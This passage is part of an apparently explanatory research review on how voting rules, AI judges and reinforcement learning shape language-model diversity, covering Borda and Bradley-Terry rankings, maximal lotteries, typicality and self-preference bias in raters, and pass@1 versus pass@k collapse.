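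A developer can use the theorem to identify which answer is worth repeating. Against rivals that give A, B and C equally often, with identical answers counted as ties, a model that always gives B wins 66.3% of the time, one that always gives A wins 50.7%, and one that picks between A and B at random wins 58.5%. The best fixed answer for this electorate is B, the compromise. Developers competing for the same votes would all have a reason to move towards B, so their models could become more like each other as well as more repetitive.

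### When compromise is a good idea

If a developer has to give everyone the same answer, B is easy to defend because it is nobody's last choice and the 51% still get their second, whereas A would leave 49% of people with their last choice. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as the response that no group strongly objects to. They also report the classic complaint that broad, middling approval can put bland options ahead of distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Many people may want a bland answer to a contested political question from an assistant they share with their opponents, but blandness is harder to defend in a poem.

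The defence also assumes that the steps between ranks are of similar size, but votes don't measure how much anyone cares. In a hypothetical case from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on customers' votes. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. If, to use invented numbers, mentioning the grant made 80 customers worse off by 1 unit each and the other 20 better off by 50 units each, it would produce a net gain of 920 units but win only 20% of the votes. With only two options, there is no compromise to choose, so the Borda count is equivalent to majority rule.

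Siththaranjan and colleagues do not conclude that strong feelings should always win, since following the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They prove that Bradley-Terry orders options by average benefit if the disagreement follows the same well-behaved random pattern for every option, but that no method can recover that order from comparisons in every case. An evaluator who defends compromise for its overall benefit is therefore relying on an assumption that can't be confirmed from the votes.

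Borda scores are also open to tactical voting. If the 51% falsely reported that they preferred C to B, the scores would become 51% for A, 50% for C and 49% for B, and A would win.

One problem with collecting a single vote per person is that an even split between two answers could come from a public that doesn't care or from two camps with strong opposing views. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each person are enough, under mild conditions, to identify the mix of voter types. A leaderboard that collected several votes from each person could therefore find factions that don't show up in the totals.

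### Leaving room for a faction

Haghtalab and colleagues built a leaderboard method on this idea. They start with two electorates choosing among six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of users rank the models alphabetically and 40% rank them in reverse. The second has ten equal-sized groups with assorted rankings. Overall, 50% of its users rank a first, 30% rank b first and 20% rank c first.

In both electorates, each model beats every model later in the alphabet by 60% to 40%, so Bradley-Terry produces the same ranking for both, with a, b and c at the top. This ranking is ideal for the second electorate, where everyone's favourite is among the top three, but in the first electorate those are the three models that 40% of users like least.

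Haghtalab and colleagues separate these cases using a criterion called local stability. A list of k models is locally stable unless more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. In the first electorate, 40% of users prefer f to all of a, b and c, which exceeds the 33% limit for a list of three, so the list is not locally stable. Replacing c with f makes it stable. A ranking is locally stable if its top k models are locally stable for every k. For k = 1 the limit is 100%, so the criterion never restricts which model comes first.

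Their algorithm fills the k places in rounds, starting with about half of them. It computes a lottery over possible groups of models, balanced so that few users would prefer any one outside model to everything in a randomly drawn group. From the groups in that lottery, it picks the one that leaves the fewest users badly served. A user is badly served if, by their own ranking, the best model in the chosen group matches or beats the best model in a randomly drawn group less than about a quarter of the time. The next round sets aside users who are already well served and fills about half of the remaining places to serve the rest. To get a full ranking, the researchers compute lists of 1, 2, 4, 8 models and so on, and stack them in that order. A simpler variant adds one model at a time.

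The definition limits the share of users who prefer an outside model to 1/k, but the proven limit is much looser, at about 16/k for a single list and about 64/k for a ranking built by doubling. Because 64/k is at least 100% until k passes 64, the theorem guarantees nothing for the top ten of such a ranking. The case for using the method in practice depends on simulations.

For the main simulation, Haghtalab and colleagues took the 20 highest-rated models in a public set of LMArena votes and fitted a separate Bradley-Terry ranking to each of the 20 largest prompt categories. They then generated artificial users whose rankings vary around these category rankings by an amount that depends on a parameter φ. The probability of a user's ranking is multiplied by φ for each pair of models it orders differently from the category ranking, so users in a category nearly agree at φ = 0.1 and differ widely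 at φ = 0.9.

| Scatter within categories | Where Bradley-Terry breaks stability | Where the new methods break it |
|---|---|---|
| φ = 0.1 | Top 4 and top 5 | Nowhere |
| φ = 0.5 | Top 5 | Nowhere |
| φ = 0.9 | Nowhere | Nowhere |

A failure at k = 4 means that more than a quarter of the simulated users preferred the same excluded model to all of the top four. Users who vary widely don't form large factions that could be left out, which explains the last row.

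The simulated users are prompt categories treated as groups of people, but one person may ask for both code and poems. Categories may also be a poor guide to who disagrees with whom. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) found that real Arena votes agree far more within a language than within a type of task. It proposes publishing a small portfolio of rankings instead of one. A ranking covers a vote if it gave the winner a high enough probability, and the paper reports that five rankings cover over 96% of votes, against 21% for the global ranking. That gap is less impressive than it looks, because a ranking that gives its higher-placed models very high win probabilities would, together with its exact reverse, cover nearly every vote, whatever people wanted.

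A site would have to change how it collects votes to use the new algorithm. The number of comparisons each participant has to make grows roughly in proportion to k. The algorithm also chooses pairs based on earlier answers, so it can't run on existing votes. It assumes that each user has one fixed ranking of the models, whatever the prompt.

### Rock, paper, scissors

Local stability is a test for lists. Maximal lotteries, a voting rule from the 1960s, assign probabilities to options, which makes them a natural target for a model that samples its answers. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, explain them with three voters who are asked for their favourite colour:

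| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Red | Blue | Green |
| Bob | Green | Red | Blue |
| Carla | Blue | Green | Red |

Red beats blue, blue beats green, and green beats red, each by two votes to one. Each voter is consistent, but the group's preferences run in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. All three colours have a Borda score of 50%, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives them equal scores and predicts a tie in every contest.

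Against a rival that always answers red, the best reply is always green. But a model that always answers green loses two thirds of the votes to a rival that switches to blue. A model that answers each colour a third of the time wins half the votes against any rival, and no other policy can guarantee as much. The score here is the win rate against the worst possible rival, so this result is consistent with the earlier proof, which assumed a fixed rival. The even mixture scores 1/2, compared with 1/3 for always answering one colour. Mixing can help because the minimum of several linear functions is concave, as with pass@2.

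In general, a maximal lottery is a set of probabilities p such that, for every rival set of probabilities q,

Σ p(y) · q(z) · [P(y beats z) − P(z beats y)] ≥ 0

No other way of answering beats the maximal lottery on average. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained copies of a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, on 2,048 artificial votes about colours. When the preferences were circular, a method that aims at the maximal lottery produced each colour about a third of the time. Standard training with a reward model produced a single colour, green, with probability close to 1. There was no real reason for green to score highest, so small accidents of training presumably determined which colour won.

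Maximal lotteries produce variety only when preferences form a cycle or tie. If one option beats every other head to head, however narrowly, it gets all the probability. In the 51/49 electorate, the maximal lottery picks A every time, so 49% of people get their last choice, which is worse for them than the Bradley-Terry compromise. Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard following the majority as a virtue. In another of their experiments, three of five voters put blue first. The lottery-style method trained the model to output blue, while standard training led it to output red, the Borda winner.

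Another argument for the lottery is that it limits how much benefit can be lost in the worst case. Halpern and colleagues bound the ratio of the best possible average benefit to the benefit a rule achieves in its worst case. When votes closely follow people's real preferences, that ratio is at least about twice as large for unpenalised Bradley-Terry training as for the maximal lottery. No rule that uses one anonymous comparison per person can improve on the lottery's worst case by more than a negligible amount.

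The lottery needs a win rate for every pair of options. Arena's November leaderboard had 427 models, which makes 90,951 pairs. Spread evenly, the site's 9.2 million votes would have given each pair about 100, enough to estimate a win rate to within about 10 percentage points. Bradley-Terry needs fewer votes because it estimates only 427 scores. A lottery would also make an odd leaderboard, since a model that narrowly beat all the others would get 100% of the probability and the other 426 would get none. So far its main use with language models has been in a training method called Nash learning from human feedback, where a model competes against versions of itself.

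### Answers in proportion to the population

A simple way to represent everyone, which social choice theorists call random dictatorship, is to pick a person at random and give that person's favourite answer. In the 51/49 electorate, it gives A 51% of the time and B 49%. But head-to-head totals don't show how many people rank each option first. Haghtalab and colleagues' two electorates have identical totals, but random dictatorship would choose between a and f in one, and among a, b and c in the other.

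Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, work with what the totals do reveal. People who rank an option first vote for it in every contest, so their share of the population can't exceed its lowest share of the vote in any contest. Kim and colleagues take this lowest share as an upper limit for each option and make the output probabilities proportional to the limits. In the 51/49 electorate the limits are 51% for A, 49% for B and 0 for C, so the rule recovers the true shares exactly. It does less well with six models:

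| Method | 51/49 electorate | 60/40 electorate | Votes it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | B first | a, b and c on top | One per person |
| Locally stable ranking | A in the top two | a and f in the top three | Many per person, on chosen pairs |
| Maximal lottery | Always A | Always a | A win rate for every pair |
| Kim and colleagues' rule | A 51%, B 49% | a 23%, the others 15% each | A win rate for every pair |

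In the 60/40 electorate, 62% of the rule's answers are b, c, d or e, which nobody ranks first, and only 15% are f, although 40% of people want it. The rule has to spread its answers this way because the same votes could have come from the electorate where b and c have real support.

Proportional answers also lower a model's win rate. Kim and colleagues tested their rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Bradley-Terry training and the maximal lottery won 78% and 77% of comparisons against a film chosen at random, and the proportional rule won 60%, so a developer who judged the methods by win rate would reject the proportional rule. To measure representation, the researchers divided how often a method recommended each film by the share of people who ranked that film first, then took the lowest ratio. A ratio of 1 means exact proportionality. The proportional rule scored 0.49 and was the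 only one of the three to represent every group. The other two scored 0 because each never recommended at least one group's favorite film.

The trade-off was smaller in a more realistic test. Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on about 52,000 prompts, with GPT-4.1 standing in for groups of people who wanted different styles of answer. The proportional rule won 84.0% of comparisons with the original model, compared with 84.8% for a standard preference-training method. The lowest ratio was 0.50 for the proportional rule and 0.38 for the standard method. When the groups instead wanted different levels of expertise, those ratios were only 0.14 and 0.13. GPT-4.1 also had to judge which group each answer suited, which added noise. Kim and colleagues say measuring proportionality in language models remains an open problem.

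A parameter in their method shifts it gradually from proportional answers towards the majority's choice. They prove that a rule that always gives every group some share can't also always pick the option that beats all others, so no setting can guarantee both.

### A separate ranking for each prompt

Some disagreement disappears once a leaderboard accounts for the prompt. A prompt-specific leaderboard uses a language model to predict a full set of Bradley-Terry scores for each prompt, so one model can lead for proofs and another for limericks. The language model can be trained on ordinary votes if the site has kept the prompts, and voters don't have to do anything new.

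Arena has built products on this kind of routing. *Introducing Max* (February 2026) describes an Arena router that uses more than 5 million votes to send each prompt to the model it rates most capable for it. Under a code name, the router ranked first on Arena's own leaderboard with a score of 1,500. In October, Arena released a version for its agent tests that matched the leading models at 37% lower cost.

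Routing by prompt helps when people disagree because they are doing different tasks, but not when they send the same prompt and want different answers. If the 51% and the 49% all ask for a metaphor about time, the ranking for that prompt is still a Borda ranking, and the router sends everyone to the same model.

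## Experiments on raters: do people and AI judges prefer the typical answer?

When a model is scored by win rate or average grade, repeating one answer helps only if raters like that answer at least slightly more than the alternatives. Raters may favour familiar, predictable text more than its quality explains, which researchers call typicality bias. If they do, the answer that scores best when repeated is often the one the model was already most likely to give. An analysis of existing ratings suggests that people have this bias, although it couldn't fully separate predictability from quality. The evidence on AI judges is mixed. Several tests link their verdicts to predictable text, but in one from November 2026 an AI judge overwhelmingly chose the less predictable stories.

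### What a rater cannot see

Even a rater who doesn't prefer typical answers can learn almost nothing from one answer about the answers a model never gives. To get around this, Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) proposed a score called HUSE in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*.

The method mixes human and machine sentences in equal numbers and has a classifier try to tell them apart. If even the best possible classifier is wrong half the time, the two distributions are identical. The ideal score is twice that classifier's error rate, so 1 means the distributions match and 0 means they don't overlap. This score equals 1 minus the total variation distance used in the random-number tests.

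A person can't replace the best classifier for telling model text from human text. Suppose people write many different headlines for a news story, all equally often, and a model always writes the same one of them. A reader who sees that headline has no reason to suspect a machine, so the reader is no better at detecting this model than at detecting a perfect imitation of people.

The best classifier for telling human sentences from machine ones compares how often people would write a sentence with how often the model would, and guesses "human" when the first number is larger. HUSE gets the second number from the model and estimates the first from the average rating of 20 crowdworkers, who score how "typical" the sentence is. On Reddit sentences, these ratings correlated at 0.92 with the logarithm of the sentences' real frequency. The researchers collected ratings for 100 human and 100 machine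 sentences per test and classified each sentence by the 16 others closest to it on the two numbers. They then repeated the classification with only the human ratings to get a quality score, and used the difference between the two results to measure lost diversity.

| Task | Temperature | Quality (raters alone) | Diversity | Combined (HUSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
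| News summaries | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Casual conversation | 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Casual conversation | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

On the raters' evidence, lowering the temperature was a large improvement. The combined score for summaries halved.

The raters were right about what they saw. At the higher temperature, the summariser wrote headlines with garbled phrases such as "effective against go-it-alone study says", and the lower temperature removed many of these. It also removed good but unusual wording. For example, a human editor had written that an American football team had shaken up its "front office", a phrase the model almost never produced at the lower temperature. Raters gave the editor's headline and the model's plainer one the same score, 4.3.

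HUSE therefore shows that raters miss collapse, but it doesn't show that they prefer it. Its quality score is highest when machine text is as typical as human text, and would fall if the machine text were noticeably more typical. The method is also hard to use on current commercial models, because it needs the probability that a model assigns to human-written sentences, which many providers don't supply.

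### Testing people for typicality bias

The most direct test of what people prefer comes from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*. They used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated each response for correctness and for overall helpfulness. To hold quality fixed, they took 6,874 pairs in which both responses answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, then checked whether the more predictable response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

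Their measure of predictability was the average log-probability per token under a base model, one without assistant training. Writing ℓ for that average, they fitted

log-odds that response 1 is rated more helpful than response 2 = α · (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)

With no bias, α would be 0. The estimate was 0.57 using the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using that of GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response that was one standard deviation more predictable than its rival had about a 59% chance of getting the higher rating. A difference of one standard deviation means that each token was, on average, about 1.8 times as probable.

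When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α fell slightly, to between 0.46 and 0.49, but the swing in win probability grew to 28 or 29 points because these pairs differed more in predictability.

There is good reason to expect some bias of this kind, because psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge easily processed statements to be truer. But two correct answers can differ in clarity, organisation or completeness, and a base model trained on a great deal of competent prose may give the clearer answer a higher probability. Raters who simply liked clear writing would then appear to like typical writing, so the estimate probably overstates the bias. A cleaner experiment would reword one answer to be more or less predictable without changing its clarity, and assign the versions to raters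 at random.

Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets, using 2,500 pairs from each and five smaller base models. The preferred response was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This check is weaker because it doesn't hold quality fixed. It also doesn't measure only human preferences, because GPT-4 labeled one of the datasets and another mixes human and machine labels.

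### From a small preference to a narrower distribution

A modest bias in ratings can have a larger effect on a model trained to please the raters. Zhang and colleagues suppose that the reward for an answer y is its true quality plus a bonus for being likely:

reward(y) = quality(y) + α · log p(y)

Here p(y) is the base model's probability of the whole answer. With this reward in place of the win rate, Zhang and Ranganath's formula for penalised training turns the bonus into an extra power of p(y), with β again the strength of the penalty:

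new probability ∝ p(y)^γ · e^(quality(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any bias makes γ greater than 1, so among equally good answers the likelier ones become more likely and the rest less likely, much as they would at a lower temperature. The base model's most likely answer gains the most. The table applies this to the imaginary varied model's metaphors about time, assuming that all the metaphors are equally good and that "everything else" stands for 47 different ones at 1% each.

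| Answer | Base model | γ = 2.14 | γ = 6.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time is a river | 20% | 41% | 61% |
| Time is a thief | 18% | 33% | 30% |
| Time is a weaver | 15% | 22% | 9% |
| The 47 others together | 47% | 3% | Under 0.1% |

The rare answers disappear first. At γ = 2.14 the three leading metaphors are still fairly balanced, but the other 47 have almost gone.

The formula gives the larger exponent, 6.7, for α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, but this calculation mixes two quantities. The formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, while the regression used the average per token. If all the answers are n tokens long, the right coefficient for the formula is 0.57/n. For a metaphor of five tokens, γ is then 2.14. For a paragraph of 100 tokens it is only 1.06, which is about the same as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.95, and even a penalty ten times weaker raises it only to 1.57. The measured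 bias could therefore greatly narrow a model's jokes and metaphors, but it is a less convincing explanation for why its long stories resemble each other.

Collecting more votes wouldn't remove the effect, because a model that fits biased votes perfectly also learns the bias. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) instead trained models to imitate people's own answers. They divided the chance that two of a model's answers match by the chance that two people's answers match, so a ratio above 1 means that the model's answers vary less than people's. On survey questions, three of four models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on enough human answers, all four came close to 1. They also prove that the gap must vanish as a model's distribution of answers approaches the human one.

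### Do AI judges prefer predictable text?

Researchers can measure how predictable a text is to an AI judge, usually with perplexity. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones.

Interest in perplexity grew out of work on self-preference, the tendency of AI judges to favour their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025; first released in 2024) compared eight AI judges with human votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred a rival's. This gap was the largest of the eight, though part of it could appear without any bias. People chose GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of these 2,238 comparisons, so some of the other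 278 votes probably reflected chance or unusual tastes, and a judge that followed general opinion would have disagreed with those votes too.

Wataoka and colleagues looked for a cause of self-preference. They grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with people's. Four of six open models favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did, and so did newer Llama models in a follow-up. For these four, the pattern was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. Self-preference could therefore be a side effect of a broader preference for predictable text. The researchers couldn't test this explanation on GPT-4, which showed the strongest self-preference, because they couldn't get its perplexities.

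Later work has sharply reduced estimates of self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, re-examined four other studies. They took questions on which a judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and measured how strongly the judge still favoured it. Then they replaced that answer with a similarly bad one from a different model. If the judge favours the replacement just as strongly, it probably does so because it can't tell which answer is right.

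This control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. In a reading-comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average 33.5% chance of winning, 7.6 points lower than it gave other models' wrong answers. But on a set of general requests, Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 points.

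These results weaken the claim that judges favour their own work because it is their own, but they do not rule out the perplexity explanation. A judge that gives predictable text higher scores will score another model's predictable mistake about as high as its own, so the control cancels out the effect that Wataoka and colleagues propose.

Evidence on model families fits that explanation. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that AI judges gave extra support to answers from models in their own family, and that those answers had a perplexity of about 2 for the judge, compared with about 4 for answers from other families. In an analysis that already adjusted for quality, style and length, adding predictability reduced the remaining same-family effect by 61%. The paper warns that this is only an association, since whatever makes an answer predictable might also make it better.

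However, predictability leaves much of the judges' behaviour unexplained. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied why AI judges tend to favour answers in English. Each judge saw one correct and one incorrect answer to an exam question, sometimes in different languages, and was told to ignore the language. If the bias were only a preference for predictable text, it should disappear when the two answers have equal perplexity.

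Perplexity explained only part of the judge's preferences. The correlation between preference and the difference in log-perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. Adding language to the statistical model helped most for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba.

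The measured correlation may understate the true one. Zhou and colleagues had to estimate perplexity from answers that GPT-4.1 had rewritten to match the judge's style, and any awkward phrasing left in those answers would add noise. Their test also used exam questions with right and wrong answers. A judge that can identify the right answer would probably rely less on familiarity than one choosing between two good metaphors.

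### When people disagree and the judge doesn't

Collapse matters most when several answers are about equally good. Jiang and colleagues, whose work on repeated metaphors was discussed at the start of this report, also collected 31,250 human judgements of answers to 50 open-ended prompts. For each prompt, 25 people graded each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of 10 pairs of answers. Most such datasets have only a few raters per item, too few to show whether people disagree or have no strong preference.

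The researchers compared people's average ratings with scores from 56 language models (based on perplexity), six reward models and four AI judges. The machine scores correlated less strongly with human ratings among answers of similar quality, and also among answers that divided the raters. They conclude that current models are poorly calibrated to people's ratings in these cases.

The drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because narrowing the range of quality lowers a correlation by itself. Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.60 with people's ratings. If we keep only a set of answers whose human ratings vary half as much, and the judge's errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to 0.35 even though the judge is no worse. Jiang and colleagues chose the similar-quality answers by removing those with unusually high or low human ratings, so some drop was inevitable.

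Selecting answers that divide the raters causes a similar problem. An answer that gets many 1s and many 5s has an average near the middle of the scale, so the averages again span a narrower range. Each average is also less certain. With 25 raters, its standard error is 0.3 if individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, but only 0.1 if the standard deviation is 0.5. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern with other ways of choosing the subsets, but any method that selects on the ratings can produce it. Because each answer has 25 raters, a better check is to split them into two groups and see how well one group's averages predict the other's on the same subset. If the correlation between the two groups falls as far as the correlation between the judge and the raters, the judge isn't causing the drop.

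Human raters often disagreed about which of two answers was better, and for some pairs their votes split almost evenly across the options. Training on such votes would give a developer only a weak incentive to favour one answer. An AI judge can make that incentive much stronger by choosing the same kind of answer nearly every time.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares stories from reasoning models with stories from ordinary ones. People preferred the reasoning models' stories 55.2% of the time, with large differences between individuals and between model families. The AI judge preferred them 98.3% of the time. The judge had agreed well with people on an earlier set of stories, so agreement on older stories didn't guarantee agreement on stories from newer models.

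Zhang and Ranganath's penalised-training formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a model starts by writing each kind of story half the time, its rival always writes the less popular kind, and β = 0.1. Training on the human votes would raise the popular kind's share to 63%, while training on the AI judge's votes would raise it to 99%.

Typicality bias doesn't explain this judge's preference. The reasoning models' stories had higher perplexity for Llama 3.1 70B, one of the judges in the study, so they were less familiar to that model. Any strong, consistent preference in a judge can therefore push models towards uniformity, even if it isn't a preference for typical text. A preference for formatting is another example. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five AI judges chose text with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, 17 to 40 points more often than people did.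 That comparison used only 30 pairs, so these figures are rough.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that AI judges differ considerably in how much they favour content that appears in only one of the two responses. However, most of the five judges shared a preference for markdown. Using a panel might dilute the judges' individual preferences, but it can't dilute one that most of them share.

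### Correcting the preference, or showing more than one answer

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, does not require changing the raters. The user asks the model for several answers at once, with a probability for each. A collapsed model gives its most typical response to any prompt, and the most typical response to a request for several answers is a varied list. In creative writing, the method increased a measure of diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level under an ordinary prompt.

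Much of the gain from verbalized sampling seems to come from asking for a list. When Claude 4 Sonnet wrote jokes, the diversity score was 17 for single requests, 51 for a plain list and 60 for a list with probabilities. When OpenAI's o3 wrote poems, the plain list scored slightly higher than verbalized sampling, 26.8 to 26.0. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling had no advantage over a simple request for all the answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o reached a coverage score of 92.8% with the simple request and 77.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. The method's success also does not confirm that typicality bias caused the collapse, because the method should help whatever the cause, as long as the model can still produce varied answers.

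Other remedies correct the preference data or the training objective. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how developers build such data, describes methods that keep good but rare answers, give unusual answers more weight, or reward novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. These methods can offset a bias towards familiar text without new judgements from raters. The developer still has to decide how much to reward rarity, since too large a reward would favour answers just for being odd.

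Evaluators could also show raters several samples from a model at once. Hashimoto and colleagues considered this but rejected it as expensive and, given HUSE, unnecessary. The idea is worth reconsidering for models whose probabilities are hidden, and two answers may be enough. Two random metaphors from the imaginary collapsed model would match 88% of the time, compared with 10% for the varied one.

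Zhang and colleagues checked their diversity measure against human ratings. They showed people pairs of poems, stories or jokes that the same model had written in response to the same request, and asked them to rate each pair from "very similar" to "very dissimilar". Each task had 90 pairs, and three people independently rated some of them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the raters' agreement was 0.87 for stories, where they compared plots, and 0.86 for jokes, where they compared punchlines. It was only 0.54 for poems, where they had to compare rhythm and imagery.

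## Training experiments: what happens when models are optimised for pass@1 or pass@k

An automatic checker that marks mathematics or code answers right or wrong doesn't reward familiar wording, so typicality bias can't explain a loss of variety there. Yet in some experiments, models trained with such a checker come to solve more problems in one attempt but fewer in 256. The effect varies with the starting model, the number of attempts and the length of training, and sometimes it doesn't appear. Changing the reward can reduce or reverse it, but often lowers pass@1 somewhat.

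### How equal rewards lead to unequal methods

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers repeats a simple loop. The model attempts a problem several times, often eight, and the checker marks each attempt right or wrong. The training software then makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used version, the size of each adjustment depends on the attempt's advantage:

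advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each wrong attempt then gets an advantage of −0.58, and each right one gets 1.73, even if one of the right attempts uses a method that the model almost never tries. If all eight are right, every advantage is 0 and the model doesn't change.

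Lochab and colleagues, who proved that this objective doesn't favour any split among correct answers, also explain why the split rarely stays where it started. A method that the model uses with probability π turns up about Kπ times in K attempts, so common methods collect more of the upward adjustments. For two correct methods, the expected change in the logarithm of their probability ratio is

η · A · K · (π₁ − π₂)

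where η is the learning rate and A is the advantage of a right attempt. The leading method therefore pulls further ahead, and it does so faster as its lead grows. As an illustration, suppose a model splits its correct attempts 60/40 between two methods, and each update moves the log-odds by a tenth of the gap between their shares. The split reaches 90/10 after about 40 updates and 99/1 after about 65.

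By then the rarer method is very unlikely to recover. A method with a probability of 1% appears in only 8% of groups of eight attempts, so training rarely raises its probability, and it becomes less likely whenever another method gains. Lochab and colleagues confirmed this process in a toy model with a few possible outputs, three of them correct. The correct output that started out most likely took over. When all three started out equally likely, chance put one slightly ahead and training widened its lead, so which one took over was arbitrary.

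Real language models are more complicated than the toy model because they use the same parameters for every method, so training on one method can improve or worsen another. The toy model shows that collapse can happen even when the reward favours no method, but not how often it happens in practice.

### Pass@1 up, pass@256 down

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model for mathematics. They trained it for 20 passes through about 7,500 competition problems, with eight attempts per problem. The table gives average scores on two harder tests, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, for a basic training method without GRPO's scaling.

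| Stage | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| After 5 epochs | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After 20 epochs | 37.7% | 70.6% |

The first five epochs produced nearly all of the gain in pass@1 and about half of the loss in pass@256. The next fifteen raised pass@1 by 0.4 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.6 points. A developer who tracked only pass@1 would have missed the decline in pass@256.

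GRPO had similar effects on the other two tests. On MATH-500, pass@1 rose from 64.5% to 77.5% while pass@256 fell from 96.2% to 93.0%. On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, pass@1 rose from 7.4% to 10.8% while pass@256 fell from 53.3% to 46.7%. That last drop is only two problems, so it would be weak evidence on its own.

These figures may overstate the permanent loss. The researchers sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, but in the early Codex experiments the best temperature was higher for many attempts than for one. A model with a more concentrated distribution might recover some of its lost solutions at a higher temperature.

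### Why another study found no consistent collapse

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compared four released reasoning models with the models they started from and found no consistent collapse in diversity. It reports that pass@k generally rose with pass@1, and that when pass@k fell, pass@1 fell too. Three of the four models had been trained with reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in each model's pass@1 and pass@10, in points.

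| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | +9.0 / +0.2 | +4.4 / +2.2 | +6.1 / −1.7 |
| II-Thought | +2.5 / −3.6 | +0.8 / +1.2 | +6.3 / +0.2 |
| Open-RS3 | +1.5 / +1.5 | −1.0 / +1.4 | −0.9 / +0.4 |

The fourth model, S1.1-7B, gained about 10 points or more at pass@10 on every test. But it learned by imitating worked solutions, so we can infer little about reinforcement learning from its gains.

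In two of the nine comparisons, pass@1 rose and pass@10 fell, which contradicts the researchers' summary. Neither drop is convincing evidence of collapse, because the larger is about one question out of 30 and the smaller is less than one question out of 40. DeepScaleR's gains are smaller on pass@10 than on pass@1 in all three tests, but that would happen even without collapse, since pass@10 starts closer to its maximum.

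The number of attempts explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. On AIME 2025, Chen, Zheng and colleagues' GRPO model was 1.7 points ahead of its base model at eight attempts, level with it at 16, and behind it at 256. Hochlehnert and colleagues stopped at ten attempts, which would have been too few to show a collapse there. On the easier MATH-500, the GRPO model was already behind at eight attempts.

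The baselines differ too. DeepScaleR, II-Thought and Open-RS3 all started from a small DeepSeek model that had already learned from a larger reasoning model's solutions, so some variety may have disappeared before the comparison began. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested models trained from that DeepSeek model with reinforcement learning, only DeepScaleR clearly improved in pass@1 across the tests, so the training probably had little effect on the other models' pass@10 either.

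Training length is harder to compare because Hochlehnert and colleagues used each model as its developers had released it. In Chen, Zheng and colleagues' checkpoints, the loss grew with longer training but was already sizeable by the fifth epoch, so stopping early would reduce it but not eliminate it.

A base model and a large k don't guarantee a decline in pass@k, however. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started from Qwen3-4B-Base and tested up to 128 attempts. Ordinary GRPO raised the model's average pass@1 on four mathematics tests from 14.3% to 23.4% and its average pass@128 from 50.2% to 53.4%. Pass@128 rose by 6 and 8 points on two of the tests and fell by less than 1 point on the other two. Pass@k may have had more room to fall for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could already solve about 80% of the OlympiadBench and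 MinervaMath problems within 256 attempts.

### Training on problems the model can already solve

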